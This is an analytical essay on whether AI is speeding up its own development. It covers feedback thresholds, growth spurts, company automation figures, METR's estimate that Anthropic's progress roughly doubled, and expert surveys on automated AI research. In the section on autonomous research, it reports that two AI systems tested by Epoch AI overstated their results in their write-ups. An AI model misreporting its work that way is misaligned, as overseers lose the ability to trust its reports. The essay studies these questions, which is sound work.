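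But the figure is an average, and the effect of each point is probably rising. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 10% and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be 16% per point, just above the threshold. Chan and colleagues, citing the calibration, conclude that the gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

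### The weakest inputs

The effect of better AI on research effort is the least certain of the three quantities, but it can also be estimated from spending. Figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) imply that making an AI one point more capable is equivalent to running 15–30% more copies of it. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. If that share is a tenth, each point adds only 1.5–3% to research effort. For each point to add 15%, the share would have to be at least half. No company publishes this share, and the 15–30% estimate is based on old figures.

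The value of r matters almost as much, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. The table varies only the growth in efficiency and still assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research, r | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

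The lowest rate covers only the main training run. The tenfold rate is one estimate for all the methods that go into a model. At that rate, the reported 9% would already exceed the threshold.

Anthropic's own scores provide a rough check on how fast efficiency is growing. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the company's figures, found that the scores rose by about 15.5 points a year before the release of Claude Opus 4.5. With training compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, the calibration predicts a rise of about 17 points a year if efficiency triples annually and 25 if it grows tenfold. The older scores therefore fit the threefold rate better, but they don't establish the current rate.

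Research effort may also be growing faster than the calibration assumes, because companies have started to devote much more computing power to AI researchers. That would lower r and raise the threshold.

The value of 6.5 depends on better algorithms being as useful as more chips. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, so the value could be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were building ever larger computers, and that researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for other kinds.

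### Growth spurts

Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration. AI will probably help more with some parts of model development than with others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts AI helps with most stop mattering.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, and no further improvement can take it past 2. Progress might accelerate early on, when each gain still saves a lot of computing, but it then stalls unless AI learns to improve the second process too.

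A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Many of the tasks AI does best may have such a limit, since tasks with easily checked results often involve speeding up existing code.

A METR experiment on training the small language model NanoGPT shows what the end of a spurt might look like. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about research in general, but it does show why a high measured effect of AI on research may not last. During a spurt, the product of the three quantities can be above 1, just as in sustained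 acceleration. Distinguishing the two requires later measurements or knowledge of which algorithms AI is improving.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Acceleration could also last but remain confined to a few kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities. AI could therefore improve rapidly at optimising code but much more slowly at managing a project or treating patients.

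For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving them. If efficiency doubles twice as often but each doubling adds half as much to broad capabilities, those capabilities improve at the same pace as before. This could happen if practical work requires data that better algorithms cannot replace.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would probably extend beyond AI research to mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can check. It might spread further if a system built to improve test scores discovered something more general, such as an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

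### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much research work AI now does. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues collect these figures:

| Company and measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of approved code that AI writes | low single digits (January 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic: lines of code added per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | about 8 times as many (spring 2026) |
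| Anthropic: R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1% (March 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic: research decisions in which Claude beat human researchers | 50% (2025 models) | 64% (April 2026) |
| OpenAI: share of research computing that runs AI coding systems | 1 (early 2026) | about 100 times as large (July 2026) |

The code figures show how quickly researchers adopted AI, but they are weak evidence about the feedback. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides frontier model development into engineering and research, and lines of code measure only engineering. An eightfold rise in code could also leave research little faster if experiments still have to wait for chips.

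The rise from 1% to 26% is closer to what the models require because it covers whole pieces of work. Still, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first, which is doubtful if the last ones involve choosing research directions.

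Claude made the better choice in 64% of research decisions. That figure is relevant to research taste, but it doesn't measure how much better the choices were. TasteVal measures how much computing good choices save, which is closer to the quantity in the growth models.

OpenAI's figure shows how much the company values AI's work. A share cannot exceed 100%, so AI coding systems must have used less than 1% of research computing six months earlier. A company short of chips is unlikely to make such a change unless it expects a large benefit. But the added computing is also an input, so if progress speeds up because OpenAI moves chips from other uses to AI researchers, part of the gain will end when it has no more chips to move.

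### Measuring productivity

The calibration lacks a measure of how much extra research better AI makes possible, and productivity studies come closest to providing one. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced software developers in early 2025 and found that AI slowed them down. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found signs that newer systems speed developers up, but the design no longer worked well because developers who expected a large benefit from AI were less willing to take part or to submit tasks that they might have to do without it. The trial therefore missed the tasks where AI helps most, and METR regards its estimate as a likely lower bound. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

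In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported. Anthropic's staff may get more from AI because they use it heavily and have early access to new systems, but both figures are self-reports. METR (2026) said that another survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects.

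Even an accurate measure of how much more productive AI makes staff would not show how much faster AI improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, or roughly a 40-fold gain in staff productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making staff work about five times as fast would be enough, and puts the corresponding figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about eight. If each doubling of staff productivity speeds up progress by the same factor, a fourfold gain would speed it up by a factor of 1.3 on Anthropic's estimate, 1.6 on the AI Futures Project's and 1.8 on Redwood's. The gap between these estimates comes from disagreement about how much research depends on chips, which productivity surveys cannot resolve.

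### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR avoided part of this problem in its assessment of Anthropic by measuring the pace of progress itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

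METR guessed that AI's own work caused about 80% of the speed-up, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

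The size of the speed-up depends on the method and the choice of starting date. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they should have, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than those of its rivals. Using data up to April 2026, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a speed-up of 1.9 with a break at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 with the break one model later.

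A similar jump has happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started training reasoning models with reinforcement learning. AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025, so it can hardly have caused that jump. METR thinks that other factors also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The assessment therefore depends most on the 80% figure, which is also the hardest part to check because it rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

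Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

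The pace of algorithmic progress could double even if feedback is below the self-sustaining threshold. At 9% per point, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency leads to a further 0.56 of a doubling through better AI, which leads to 0.56 of that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 doublings. Growth in staff and chips would therefore eventually produce more than twice as much algorithmic progress as it would without AI's help. The pace would then level off, and it would fall if staff and chips stopped growing. One comparison between two periods can't show that acceleration is self-sustaining, because the pace would have to keep rising by more than growth in staff and chips can explain.

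### Can AI do research on its own?

Most of the company data concern AI that works under human direction. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could supply the central idea itself. It asked two systems to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

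This is early evidence that AI systems still needed people for part of the work in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about how strong the feedback is, because people can supply the ideas while AI does the coding and runs the experiments. Still, if AI continues only to carry out human ideas, the supply of good ideas will eventually limit the speed-up, as in a growth spurt.

### What researchers expected

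Most systematic surveys of expert opinion predate these results. In a pilot study published in August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute was by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record in forecasting contests, gave it 8%.

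METR's 2026 finding can be compared with that threshold if, as the calibration assumes, each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to the index. Growth 1.9 times as fast would then be nearly halfway from the old pace to three times that pace, with more than two years left. But the finding covers a single company, and the figure for all developers, 1.4, would be only a fifth of the way. The speed-up surprised even specialists such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who, according to Mowshowitz, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

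Some people inside AI companies expect full automation soon. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Cunningham and colleagues count this forecast as evidence for acceleration but stress that full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because returns to research may diminish too steeply.

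*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the fullest account of researchers' reasons for their views. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025: seven at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

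Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

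Each group had reasons to distrust the other's judgement. One former company researcher said that people inside had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Others pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and sceptics noted that the companies need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation. The speed-up at Anthropic since then is closer to what the company researchers expected, while the rejected papers give some support to the academics' doubts about fully automated research.

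The interviews are a poor guide to how common each view is, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited accepted, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews also cannot show whether researchers expect hyperbolic growth. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion to interviewees as a self-sustaining process "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities", so a researcher could agree that one was possible without expecting doubling times to shrink.
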